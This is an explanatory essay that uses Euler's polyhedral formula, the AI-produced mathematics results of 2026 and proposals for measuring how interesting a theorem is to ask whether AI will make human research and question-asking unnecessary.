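# Will AI Make Human Research and Question-Asking Unnecessary, and What Would a Plateau Imply?

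## What it would mean for human researchers to be unnecessary

Research means answering questions that nobody has answered yet. People have long used machines for parts of it, mostly for calculating, searching and keeping records. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the work that used to require a trained person. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026 that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, the mathematician Po-Shen Loh (2026) wrote that mathematics had reached a moment of existential crisis.

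The question in the title of Loh's essay has no single answer, because research consists of several different activities, and a machine may be superb at one and poor at another. The word "need" is also ambiguous, since a person who can't help get a result may still be the reason anyone wanted it.

### The stages of research

There is no settled account of how discoveries happen. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, split the process into setting an agenda, formalizing ideas, proposing conjectures, and solving and verifying, a scheme they admit is imperfect. A slightly finer version has six stages: choosing a question, framing definitions, conjecturing, proving (or, outside mathematics, testing), checking, and digesting the result. One small eighteenth-century theorem went through all six. The stages overlap, and researchers go back and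 forth between them.

The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler wanted to put the geometry of solids on the same footing as the geometry of flat figures. His first paper on the subject builds up to the task of classifying all solids, which Stemkoski calls a grand problem in *Investigating Euler's Polyhedral Formula Using Original Sources*. Euler chose this problem when he could have gone on measuring volumes, as many geometers had. Burtsev and colleagues count deciding which questions are worth asking among the most distinctly human acts in research. They trace such questions to practical problems outside a field and to the internal logic of its theories.

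To classify solids, Euler had to decide what to count. He named three parts of a solid, now called corners (or vertices), edges and faces. Malkevitch (2004), in *Euler's Polyhedral Formula*, suspects that earlier geometers missed Euler's discovery largely because they did not see solids as structures made of such parts. Malkevitch adds that Euler does not seem to have seen them that way either: Euler counted the parts, but still thought of a corner as a solid angle and not as a dot in a network. The word for the solids themselves, polyhedra, is even harder to define. For example, it is unclear whether a cube with a triangular tunnel bored through it is a polyhedron, because two of its faces now have holes in them and so are no longer polygons. Mathematicians have changed the definition several times.

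With the parts named, anyone can start counting.

| Solid | Corners (V) | Edges (E) | Faces (F) | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Wedge | 6 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Square pyramid | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Dodecahedron | 20 | 30 | 12 | 2 |

The last column does not change. The size of the solid and the angles between its faces don't matter either, an insight that the mathematics magazine Plus credits to Euler. Euler reported the pattern in a letter of 1750. In the paper, he admitted he had no firm proof and instead checked the pattern on pyramids, wedges, prisms and other families of solids.

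At that point the formula was a *conjecture*, a statement that someone puts forward as probably true but nobody has yet proved. Whether it holds for every solid was an *open problem*, a precisely stated question that nobody has yet answered, with or without a guess at the answer. Making a conjecture is an achievement of its own. As Malkevitch puts it, "One can not prove conjectures that have not been made." For example, René Descartes knew facts from which the formula follows a century before Euler, but he never took the extra step needed to reach it.

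The next step is a proof, an argument that covers every case, including those nobody has examined. Euler tried to prove the formula by cutting a solid into simpler pieces, but his attempt failed. *The Flaw in Euler's Proof of His Polyhedral Formula* (Francese and Richeson, 2007) explains why. Adrien-Marie Legendre seems to have given the first correct proof. The proof below, which Malkevitch retells, is based on Karl von Staudt's approach and requires only counting.

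If you remove one face of a rubber cube and stretch the rest flat on a table, you get a network of 8 dots and 12 lines, with five regions inside it. The missing face becomes everything outside the network, so there are still six regions. You can picture the lines as dikes, the five inner regions as dry fields, and the outside as the ocean. If you only breach dikes that have water on one side and a dry field on the other, each breach floods exactly one field. Flooding every field therefore takes F − 1 breaches, where F is the number of faces, which is five breaches for the cube.

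Look at the dikes still standing. They connect all the dots, because each breached dike belonged to a ring around a field that was still dry, and the rest of the ring offered a way round. They also enclose nothing, or there would be a dry patch left. Mathematicians call such a network a tree, and a tree always has one line fewer than it has dots: start from a single dot, and every further dot costs one line. That makes V − 1 dikes, or seven for the cube. Every dike was either breached or left standing, so

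E = (F − 1) + (V − 1),

and moving the terms around gives V − E + F = 2. For the cube, 12 = 5 + 7. Nothing in the argument depends on its being a cube.

In other sciences, experiments take the place of proofs, and they involve difficulties that the dikes do not. Burtsev and colleagues list some of them: mixing reagents, culturing cells, waiting for reactions, and coping with noisy data.

Somebody then has to check the argument. Usually other mathematicians read it, and they miss things. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes mistakes in the published literature as common. The alternative is a *formal proof*, which is written so that a program can check every step. The best-known program for this is *Lean*. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language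 in which definitions, statements and proofs are all code, and compiling the code checks each proof against its statement. Lean's kernel does the checking, and a shared library, Mathlib, supplies definitions and theorems that others have already written. Once the kernel accepts a proof, nobody has to read the proof to know that the statement holds.

Researchers have formalized Euler's formula several times. *Formalizing the Face Lattice of Polyhedra* (2021) lists versions in three older proof assistants. In *Euler's Polyhedron Formula*, Paulson (2026) ported one of them to a fourth, Isabelle. Paulson's version also covers the formula's counterpart in higher dimensions.

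A formal proof certifies only the formal statement, which may not be the one anyone intended. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that for any whole number n above 2 there are no natural numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The theorem assumes that the natural numbers begin at 1. If a formal version accidentally includes zero, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ refutes it, and the refutation can be formally certified. In *Euler's polyhedron formula*, Alama (2025) describes submitting a Lean version of the formula and hearing from a reviewer that it proved a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The reviewer also asked what the abstract objects in the code had to do with real polyhedra. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave people one task after the kernel has checked the proof, which is to judge whether the statement, assumptions and definitions are faithful to the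 mathematics.

The last stage is *digestion*, which means turning a correct proof into something people can understand, teach and build on. For Euler's formula this took most of a century, and much of the value came from it. Augustin-Louis Cauchy noticed that the formula is about networks of dots and lines. Others asked where it fails. A picture frame with a square profile has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces if the joints between its four sides count as edges, and 16 − 32 + 16 is 0 instead of 2. The proof fails here because it relies on the unstated assumption that a closed ring of dikes separates an inside from an outside. That is true on a flat table or a sphere, but on a surface with a hole through it, a ring can run around the hole and separate nothing. For a surface with g such holes, the right-hand side is 2 − 2g.

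So the number 2 is a fact about the sphere. Stemkoski points out that Euler wrote the formula as V + F = E + 2 and never in today's usual form, V − E + F = 2. Stemkoski suggests this may be because Euler saw a way to work out one count from the other two, whereas a modern reader sees a quantity that stays fixed and tells surfaces apart. Attempts to generalize the formula laid the foundations of topology, the study of properties that survive stretching. *Theory-building* is the creation of a framework like this, in which many new questions can be stated and answered, and it directly affects which question researchers choose next.

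### Setting a language model to work

The AI systems are mostly language models, programs trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text they receive. A user types in a problem, perhaps with some relevant papers, and the model writes out a long chain of reasoning and then an answer. To get further, engineers run the model as an *agent*, in a loop with access to tools such as a search engine or a programming environment. An agent using Lean, for example, searches Mathlib for useful theorems, writes a piece of proof and compiles it. If Lean rejects the code, the model receives the error messages and tries again. Zhang and colleagues ran many such agents in parallel, each working towards an intermediate statement fixed in advance.

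A person normally writes the first instruction, though Klowden and Tao note that this step, too, can now be largely automated. Even when a person writes it, the instruction can leave much of the choice of question to the AI. For example, someone who types "find something interesting about polyhedra" has chosen much less than Euler did.

### Three senses of "needed"

People are *needed for production* if the results would not arrive without them, or would arrive more slowly or cost more. They are *needed for direction* if research would not address questions worth answering without them. They are *needed for the purpose* if the research is meant to give people understanding, because research that leaves them out would not achieve that aim.

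Chess is the familiar case of production and purpose coming apart. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and Kasparov (2026), in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, claims to have been the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose a job to a machine. Nobody has to ask a person for the best move any more. Yet on February 17, 2026, according to *State of Chess*, an update from the website Chess.com, people played 23,035,551 games against each other there, with games against bots left out of the count. A game between two engines is no substitute for someone who wants to play. (Direction hardly comes up in chess, since the rules fix what every player is trying to do. Research has no such rules, which limits how far the comparison goes.)

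People can also be needed only to direct research. *Tau Ceti*, from Lean FRO, is a library of formal mathematics in which AIs must write everything, while people direct and review the roadmaps that lay out what it should contain. If its users wanted only a stock of verified theorems for other programs to draw on, and did not care whether anyone read them, they would need people only to decide what the AIs should work on.

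Human researchers could be necessary only for producing results. In a medical laboratory, for example, an AI might pick the disease, design the experiments and interpret the data, while a technician handles the cell cultures because no robot does it as cheaply. The patients want a cure and have no interest in an explanation. The laboratory cannot do without the technician, but it needs them for manual work rather than scientific judgment.

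People who argue about whether human researchers will become unnecessary often mean different things by "unnecessary", so both sides can be right without addressing each other's point. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Quanta Magazine, is talking about production when he says he does not expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". The discussion in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), recorded at that summer's world congress of mathematicians, was about purpose, and focused on what mathematicians value about doing mathematics.

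Whether research still needs people to direct it depends on whether machines can take over *question-asking*, which means choosing or inventing the problems, conjectures and definitions that research works on. In Euler's case, this included wanting to classify solids, deciding to count their parts, and guessing how the counts were related. A system that could only prove things would have had nothing to prove until someone had done all this.

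A less obvious question about production is whether progress depends on human understanding. Suppose a machine had given Euler a correct proof of his formula that was too long and tangled for anyone to follow. The formula would have been certain, but it is not clear that it would have led to topology. If people have to understand each result before anyone can ask the next good question, research can move only as fast as they understand the results, and people remain necessary for production however well machines prove theorems. If machines can do without that step, research can advance beyond what anyone understands.

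No advance in AI capability settles whether the purpose of research is human understanding, because that is a question about values. A better machine may explain its results better, but people still have to understand them for themselves.

### Why the level of a plateau matters

All this assumes that AI keeps improving, and it might not. A *plateau* is a lasting halt or sharp slowdown in the growth of AI capabilities at some stated level. The level determines what work is left for people, though discussions of plateaus tend to focus on the date, which determines how long people have to adapt. If progress stopped in 2040 with systems that could prove almost any conjecture but could not identify which ones were worth proving, researchers would have a great deal of work, most of it in choosing questions. They would have less to do if progress stopped in 2028 with systems that also chose questions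 better than any person.

A plateau would also not restore roles that human researchers had already lost to AI. If chess engines never improved again, grandmasters still could not beat them. Research is more complicated than chess because AI could plateau in some parts of it and not others. It could stop improving at framing definitions while still getting better at proofs, or stop improving at laboratory work but not at mathematics.

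## Problems set by people and solved by AI

AI has advanced furthest in proving theorems, and most of the famous results date from May to November 2026. A proof of an old conjecture is evidence about only one stage of research. Judging how much of the other stages AI has taken over requires knowing who posed the question, who decided to work on it, and what people did with the answer.

Many of the questions came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who scattered hundreds of open problems through his papers. Some were too ambiguous to solve as written. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collected the problems on a website and, according to Quanta Magazine, settled on the most sensible version of each ambiguous one. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", some because somebody noticed that an older paper had already solved them. AI companies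 then adopted Bloom's list as a ready-made test for their models.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from the grid by using a different distance. Each point in a grid has four neighbors at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those twelve points 1 away, which makes about 6n pairs. Distances whose squares can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give even more pairs. Using such distances, Erdős got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The c/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

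Erdős conjectured that nobody could do essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is n^(4/3). Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, recount that Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. Noga Alon writes there that probably every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

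In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture (OpenAI, 2026). The company had run the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. Accounts differ on who typed in the question. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) names Lijie Chen, while *OpenAI chatbot solves 80-year-old math problem, drawing praise from experts* (Ngo, 2026) names Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke. The model produced the mathematics in one go, so this is an *autonomous result*, meaning that people supplied at most the problem statement and checked the output.

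The construction starts from Erdős's grid. If you read the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, the grid becomes a number system with its own factorizations. In it, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies at distance 1 from zero. The neighbors at distance 5 came from this factorization. Each further prime that factors this way gives more numbers at distance 1 from zero. Erdős used more and more primes in this one number system, whereas the model used a fixed set of primes in an infinite sequence of larger number systems.

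A number in one of these larger systems has several versions, which you can plot together as a single point in a space made of f planes, where f grows along the sequence. The whole numbers of the system, suitably scaled, form a regular lattice in that space. The proof needs many lattice steps that have length 1 in every plane. The construction takes all the lattice points in a bounded window and keeps only their positions in the first plane. These positions are all different, and any two points that were one such step apart are now exactly 1 apart in that plane.

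Suppose the window holds at most A^f points and yields about B^f pairs, where A and B stay fixed as f grows. If B is larger than A, the number of pairs is roughly n^(log B / log A) or more, and that exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount. With A = 100 and B = 110, the exponent would be about 1.02.

Keeping B above A is hard because the lattice usually thins out in larger number systems, which leaves fewer pairs. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had published the remedy in 1964 by showing that the thinning per plane stays bounded in some endless sequences of number systems. Number theorists also knew how to make a chosen prime, such as 101, break into as many factors as possible in every system of the sequence. Those factors come in f pairs, so choosing one from each pair gives 2^f combinations. Allowing repeated factors gives enough steps of length 1 to outweigh the losses.

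OpenAI's proof gave no figure for the gain, but the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gives a minute one, with an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. For this gain to double the number of pairs relative to n, n would need some 5 × 10^36 digits. The proof still refutes Erdős's conjecture, which rules out any fixed gain in the exponent. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon raised the exponent to 1.014114 (Senger 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). With Sawin's exponent, and ignoring constants, about 2 × 10^21 points are enough for a doubling. Aaronson mentions a later claim of about 1.034. The upper bound is still n^(4/3).

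People kept working on the problem after the disproof. Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, wrote a shorter version that uses one prime where the model had used many. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal proof in 14,831 lines of Lean, which assumes two earlier results. Senger's attempt to lower the ceiling had been stuck since 2021, and Senger released it because people were interested in the problem again.

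The disproof also led to another one. In the 1970s, Erdős and Endre Szemerédi had conjectured that if the numbers in a large set of N numbers are added in pairs and multiplied in pairs, including each with itself, at least one of the two counts of different results must be close to N². The numbers from 1 to 10, for example, give only 19 different sums but 42 different products, while the ten powers of two from 1 to 512 give 55 sums but only 19 products. Within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians including Sawin had found sets of real numbers that violate the conjecture. Aaronson writes that people did almost all the work, directly inspired by the unit distance result, and that the question stayed open for whole numbers.

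People had missed the first construction partly because the search was discouraging. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed. Sawin explains that in any one fixed number system, the natural generalization of Erdős's grid gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of number systems. Bloom says a person would have needed, among other things, to try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed and to know the right area of number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled it for that purpose, but nobody had a reason to.

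So people were held back more by having no reason to spend time on the right approach than by being unable to carry it out. OpenAI didn't need a reason, because trying one more problem from a list takes little effort. Daniel Litt notes that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from going through whole lists of problems.

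### From August to November

On August 1 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. The results ranged from group theory to lattice cryptography, and Slashdot quotes a Forbes report that each problem had been open for at least ten years. The company said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model formalized the results. OpenAI chose which problems to try and which results to publish.

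The choice of target was less straightforward in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. The question is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a breakdown can happen in finite time. OpenAI had heard rumors on September 1 that two of the prize problems had fallen, and set its agents to work on every open prize problem and a few other problems. The agents had a solution on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them started, and the Lean proof took another 17 hours. These dates come from statements by both sides that Willison (2026) quotes or summarizes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

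The rumors had a basis. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, with heavy use of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster said in a statement that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after word of their work had reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts they had put into Codex, and says he got no answer. The two men published their own results with Lean formalizations (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*). Even if only the rumor reached OpenAI, news that somebody has solved a problem is useful because it helps others decide where to spend their effort. The agents found their proof without Buckmaster and Alpöge, but OpenAI decided to look for it then partly because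 of their work.

It is also uncertain whether the agents answered the intended question, and Lean cannot settle this. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. Each result used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later. OpenAI listed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% had complete Lean proofs. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which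 Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

One of the papers concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that they all lie on the center line, at ½. Until October, nobody had ruled out zeros in any part of the strip with a fixed width, only in a region that narrows as you go up. The October paper proves that none of these zeros lie to the right of ⅞ or, by symmetry, to the left of ⅛. This result took much more computing than the others.

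Reactions in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) show how closely the model had drawn on living people's work. Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick, replacing a geometric object with something from a different field, in the solutions to two very different problems. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release altogether, protesting that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) responded by imagining G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had requested proofs of all those identities. The protest does point to a real distinction, because mathematicians had posed these problems but a company decided to attack 4,000 of them at once.

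*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) reports that on November 20 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found together with Claude, and released about seventeen million lines of Lean. The next day Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement the code proves is the standard Riemann hypothesis, the one thing Lean's kernel cannot check. The collaboration makes this a less clear case of an autonomous result than the unit distance disproof.

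### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

A proof has to cover every case, but a counterexample is a single object that you can look for by guessing repeatedly. If AI's successes were mostly counterexamples, they might be due more to repeated guessing than to mathematical depth.

When Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, first heard about the unit distance result in May, he mistakenly believed that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn that the result was a disproof. To explain his relief, Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The series for the unit distance problem is fairly short. The first hint is to look for a counterexample, and the rest lead from Erdős's grid to number systems of growing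 size. Gowers guesses that the proof of a sister problem, about how many *different* distances n points must determine, would have needed a much longer series.

Gowers returned to the subject on August 12 in a blog post, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers accepts that language models can prove difficult statements, but argues that their strongest proofs did not match their strongest disproofs. Some of the disproofs were also less dramatic than they sounded. One of the August results was the first example of a group that is not "sofic", meaning roughly that finite shufflings cannot imitate it well, but Gowers doubts that many experts had firmly believed that every group was sofic.

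Gowers lists eight ways to look for an example. Broad knowledge and a huge number of attempts help with several of them, such as trying the standard examples or picking an object at random. Others depend on sensing whether you are making progress, which Gowers calls having a nose. Models may lack this sense because published proofs leave out failed attempts, so there are few examples in the training text of people giving up on an idea. A fast system also has less need to give up. Gowers would consider this weakness overcome when a model finds a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying.

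*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and checks which have been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people obtained over the previous decade. The share was similar in the October release, where Leech and colleagues classify 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples, though the two counts probably overlap.

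AI does not produce counterexamples unusually often, so the popular version of the claim is wrong. Gowers's version was about the strongest results, so frequencies cannot refute it. But results from the autumn made it out of date too, as Gowers had expected. The October theorem on the zeta function and the Riemann hypothesis are both statements about infinitely many zeros, and nobody could prove either by lucky guessing. Whether a model has passed the cap-set test is less clear. The October paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which sounds more like a technical achievement than a surprise. People will have to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they can say whether it passes.

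### Failed attempts

News coverage reports AI's successes but mostly omits its failures. Wood warned in May that the unit distance result came without any record of the times AI had wrongly claimed a proof. In a few cases, the number of attempts is known and can be compared with the number of successes.

| Problems tried | Number tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus (May 2026) | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
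| FrontierMath: Open Problems, by any AI system (August 2026) | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | about 234 in full | 6% |

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of unsolved research problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that AI had solved three of them, which were among the less interesting ones. That count predates the autumn's results, so it is probably out of date. OpenAI did not disclose what share of attempts succeeded in producing Astra's ten August results, but Understanding AI guessed that it was at most 1% to 5%.

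Everyone who had previously tried the problems on these lists had failed, so solving six in a hundred for a few hundred dollars a problem is a lot. Failures have not lasted long either. OpenAI had tried the Millennium problems without success before August, and solved one in September. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Anthropic published an attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis in August, three months before the proof.

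A failed attempt can still waste people's time. Gowers describes a model that could not answer a question but had reduced it to a narrower one, which seems promising at first, but less so after five such reductions with no visible progress. Lean proofs protect against false claims of success, but more than half of the problems in the October release came without a complete Lean proof.

### Who chose the questions

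There is now a strong case that people are no longer needed to produce solutions to precisely stated problems in mathematics. Models have found proofs in hours or days that people had failed to find for decades, sometimes with only the problem statement to work from. These proofs relied on earlier human work, such as Sauer's trick and the number theory of the 1960s, but that work is already in print, and models can use it again without new human work.

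The same results are little evidence of whether AI can ask good questions. Erdős, Riemann and the other mathematicians on the lists chose the questions, and people like Bloom made them precise. AI companies picked those questions because everyone could tell how valuable a solution would be. The ranking by djbinder includes only problems people have written about, and Epoch's collection includes only problems somebody has posed, so neither measures a model's ability to invent new questions.

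People supplied the problems, but the models made some choices about how to attack them. Arul Shankar, who read the unit distance model's reasoning, noticed that the model spent most of it trying to refute a conjecture that nearly everyone believed but that turned out to be false.

OpenAI ended its May announcement by saying that people choose the problems that matter and decide what to pursue next. This accurately described how the company had divided the work, but did not show that it had to be divided that way. That month, Gowers guessed that AI would soon build theories, formulate definitions and ask interesting questions at a high level.

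## What makes a question worth asking

Lean can usually check whether a proof is correct, but there is no such check for whether a question is worth asking. In *Mathematics*, He (2025) treats finding proofs and finding interesting problems as two kinds of work, and gives the example of Carl Friedrich Gauss. At sixteen, Gauss looked at tables of prime numbers and guessed that there are about x/ln x primes below x. For x = 1,000,000, this formula gives 72,382, and the true count is 78,498. His guess became one of the central theorems about primes, although nothing in the definition of a prime suggests counting them.

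Axioms don't help us choose a question either. You can derive from the usual axioms of arithmetic that 317 + 458 = 775, that 318 + 458 = 776, and so on forever, and each of these statements is as true as any famous theorem. A machine could print every consequence of the axioms one after another. Researchers tried this in the 1950s, calling it the "British Museum algorithm". Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, notes that it yields almost nothing anyone would call mathematics.

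Venkatesh's *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* quotes an example from Edward Huntington, an American mathematician who studied systems of axioms (or postulates). Suppose a system of logic has symbols only for "and" and "not", and somebody then defines "a or b" as "not (not-a and not-b)". If you ask what "a and (b or c)" equals, the only possible answer is "(a and b) or (a and c)". But, Huntington wrote, "there is nothing in the postulates which requires us to ask the question." Nothing requires us to define "or" either. Huntington thought that the question, the definition and even the postulates all came from human choice.

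Henri Poincaré wrote in *L'Invention Mathématique* that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but nearly all of them are uninteresting, so invention is a matter of discernment. He thought the facts most worth having are those we can use many times. In a world with 60 billion equally common chemical elements, every pebble you picked up would probably consist of something unknown, and whatever you had learned about other pebbles would be useless. Science is possible because our world is more repetitive than that.

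*Research taste* is the ability to judge which questions and approaches will prove fruitful before anyone has done the work. People who have it can't always explain it, so it is hard to tell whether a machine could acquire it.

### Two ideas from 1967, and an easy theorem

In January 1967, Robert Langlands sent the number theorist André Weil a 17-page handwritten letter and suggested that Weil throw it away if he had no patience for speculation. The letter led mathematicians to search for links between equations and certain highly symmetrical functions.

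A small case shows what such a link looks like. Take the equation x³ = 2 and look for solutions in clock arithmetic, where you count up to a prime number p and then start again from zero. On a clock with 5 hours there is one solution, 3, because 3³ = 27 is five full turns plus 2. On a 7-hour clock there are none, and on a 31-hour clock there are three (4, 7 and 20). Now multiply out an infinite product that appears to have nothing to do with the equation:

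q × (1 − q⁶)(1 − q¹²)(1 − q¹⁸)… × (1 − q¹⁸)(1 − q³⁶)(1 − q⁵⁴)…

= q − q⁷ − q¹³ − q¹⁹ + q²⁵ + 2q³¹ − q³⁷ + 2q⁴³ + …

For every prime p above 3, the number of solutions is one more than the number in front of qᵖ. There is no q⁵ term, so the 5-hour clock has one solution. The −1 in front of q⁷ means no solutions, and the 2 in front of q³¹ means three.

Mathematicians already knew matches like this for some kinds of equation. Langlands proposed that they belong to one general pattern, and described it precisely enough for others to work on. Proving parts of this pattern, and extending it, has occupied a large share of number theory ever since. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, the main step was to establish a match of this type for a large family of equations. (Others had conjectured that particular match before 1967, and the Langlands program absorbed it.)

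In a three-page paper the same year, David Kazhdan defined a property of groups, which are collections of moves that you can combine and undo. Suppose the moves rotate arrows in some space, perhaps one with infinitely many dimensions. Even when the moves barely shift some arrow, there is often no arrow that they leave exactly in place. For example, if the basic move turns a flat plane by a hundredth of a degree, it shifts every arrow slightly. Kazhdan singled out the groups for which this cannot happen. A group has *property (T)* if there is a finite list of its moves and a fixed threshold such that, whenever every move on the list shifts the same arrow of length 1 by less than the threshold, some arrow stays exactly in place under every move in the group.

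Kazhdan used property (T) to prove that certain infinite groups consist of combinations of finitely many basic moves. His definition doesn't involve networks, but in 1973 Grigory Margulis used it to construct expanders. These are networks in which each point has only a few links, but you can't separate the network into two large parts without cutting a great many links. In Margulis's networks, the moves of a suitable group carry points along the links. If such a network had a bottleneck, you could label the points on one side +1 and those on the other side −1, and the moves would leave this list of labels almost unchanged. Property (T) would then guarantee a list of labels, not all equal, that the moves leave exactly unchanged, which is impossible in a connected network. Computer scientists now use expanders in error-correcting codes and many other areas.

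Finding a good definition can also be most of the work of producing a theorem. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis discusses Theorem 0.5, from an old preprint, and ranks it second among Bessis's own mathematical results. The proof took only a few pages once the preliminaries were in place, and those were conceptually easy because they mostly meant reworking a dozen or so older papers with slightly more general axioms. Writing the exact statement was also straightforward. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like Theorem 0.5" and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. Bessis later used one of the new definitions to settle a classical problem, and that result did far more for Bessis's standing than the definitions had.

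This is one mathematician's account of an unusually smooth piece of work, and Bessis says research is not always like that. Bessis also never wrote out the hundreds of pages of details, much of which other people later supplied in a book. Still, a system asked only to prove Theorem 0.5 would have missed what Bessis considers the achievement.

### Putting a number on interest

Designers need to give a machine a goal if it is to choose its own questions. Most formal proposals develop Poincaré's idea that a valuable fact is one you can reuse. They measure how much a new idea shortens the description of everything else.

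The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's version, in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), applies to any learner, including infants and artists. Let h be everything the learner has observed so far, and C(p, h) the number of bits it takes to store h using the learner's current method p. If the learner finds a better method p′, the simplest measure of interest is the saving:

interest = C(p, h) − C(p′, h)

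Someone who sees the pattern in the list 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to a million can store "the first thousand squares" instead of a thousand numbers. Noticing the pattern is interesting because it shortens what they have to store, but it is interesting only once, because after that the list can't be shortened further. Random noise is never interesting, because no method shortens it.

*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) applies a similar idea to theorems. It proposes that a good library of theorems is short but allows as many statements as possible to be proved within a fixed number of steps, k. A new theorem is useful if it adds little length and makes many more statements provable within k steps. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" into one giant theorem doesn't help, because the result is as long as the original hundred.

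They also suggest that useful theorems tend to be surprising. If a learner gives a statement probability P of being true, then finding out is worth, on average,

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P) bits.

For example, if mathematicians had been 95% sure of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, settling it would have had an expected value of 0.29 bits. The disproof would have provided 4.3 bits because it was the unlikely answer. But the same formula gives a full bit to the question of whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is even, and hardly anyone wants to know that. A question worth asking must also be useful, and usefulness is much harder to calculate. Bengio and Whitammer accept that nobody can compute how well a library compresses all provable statements, and suggest looking at how later proofs use a theorem and how often they do so.

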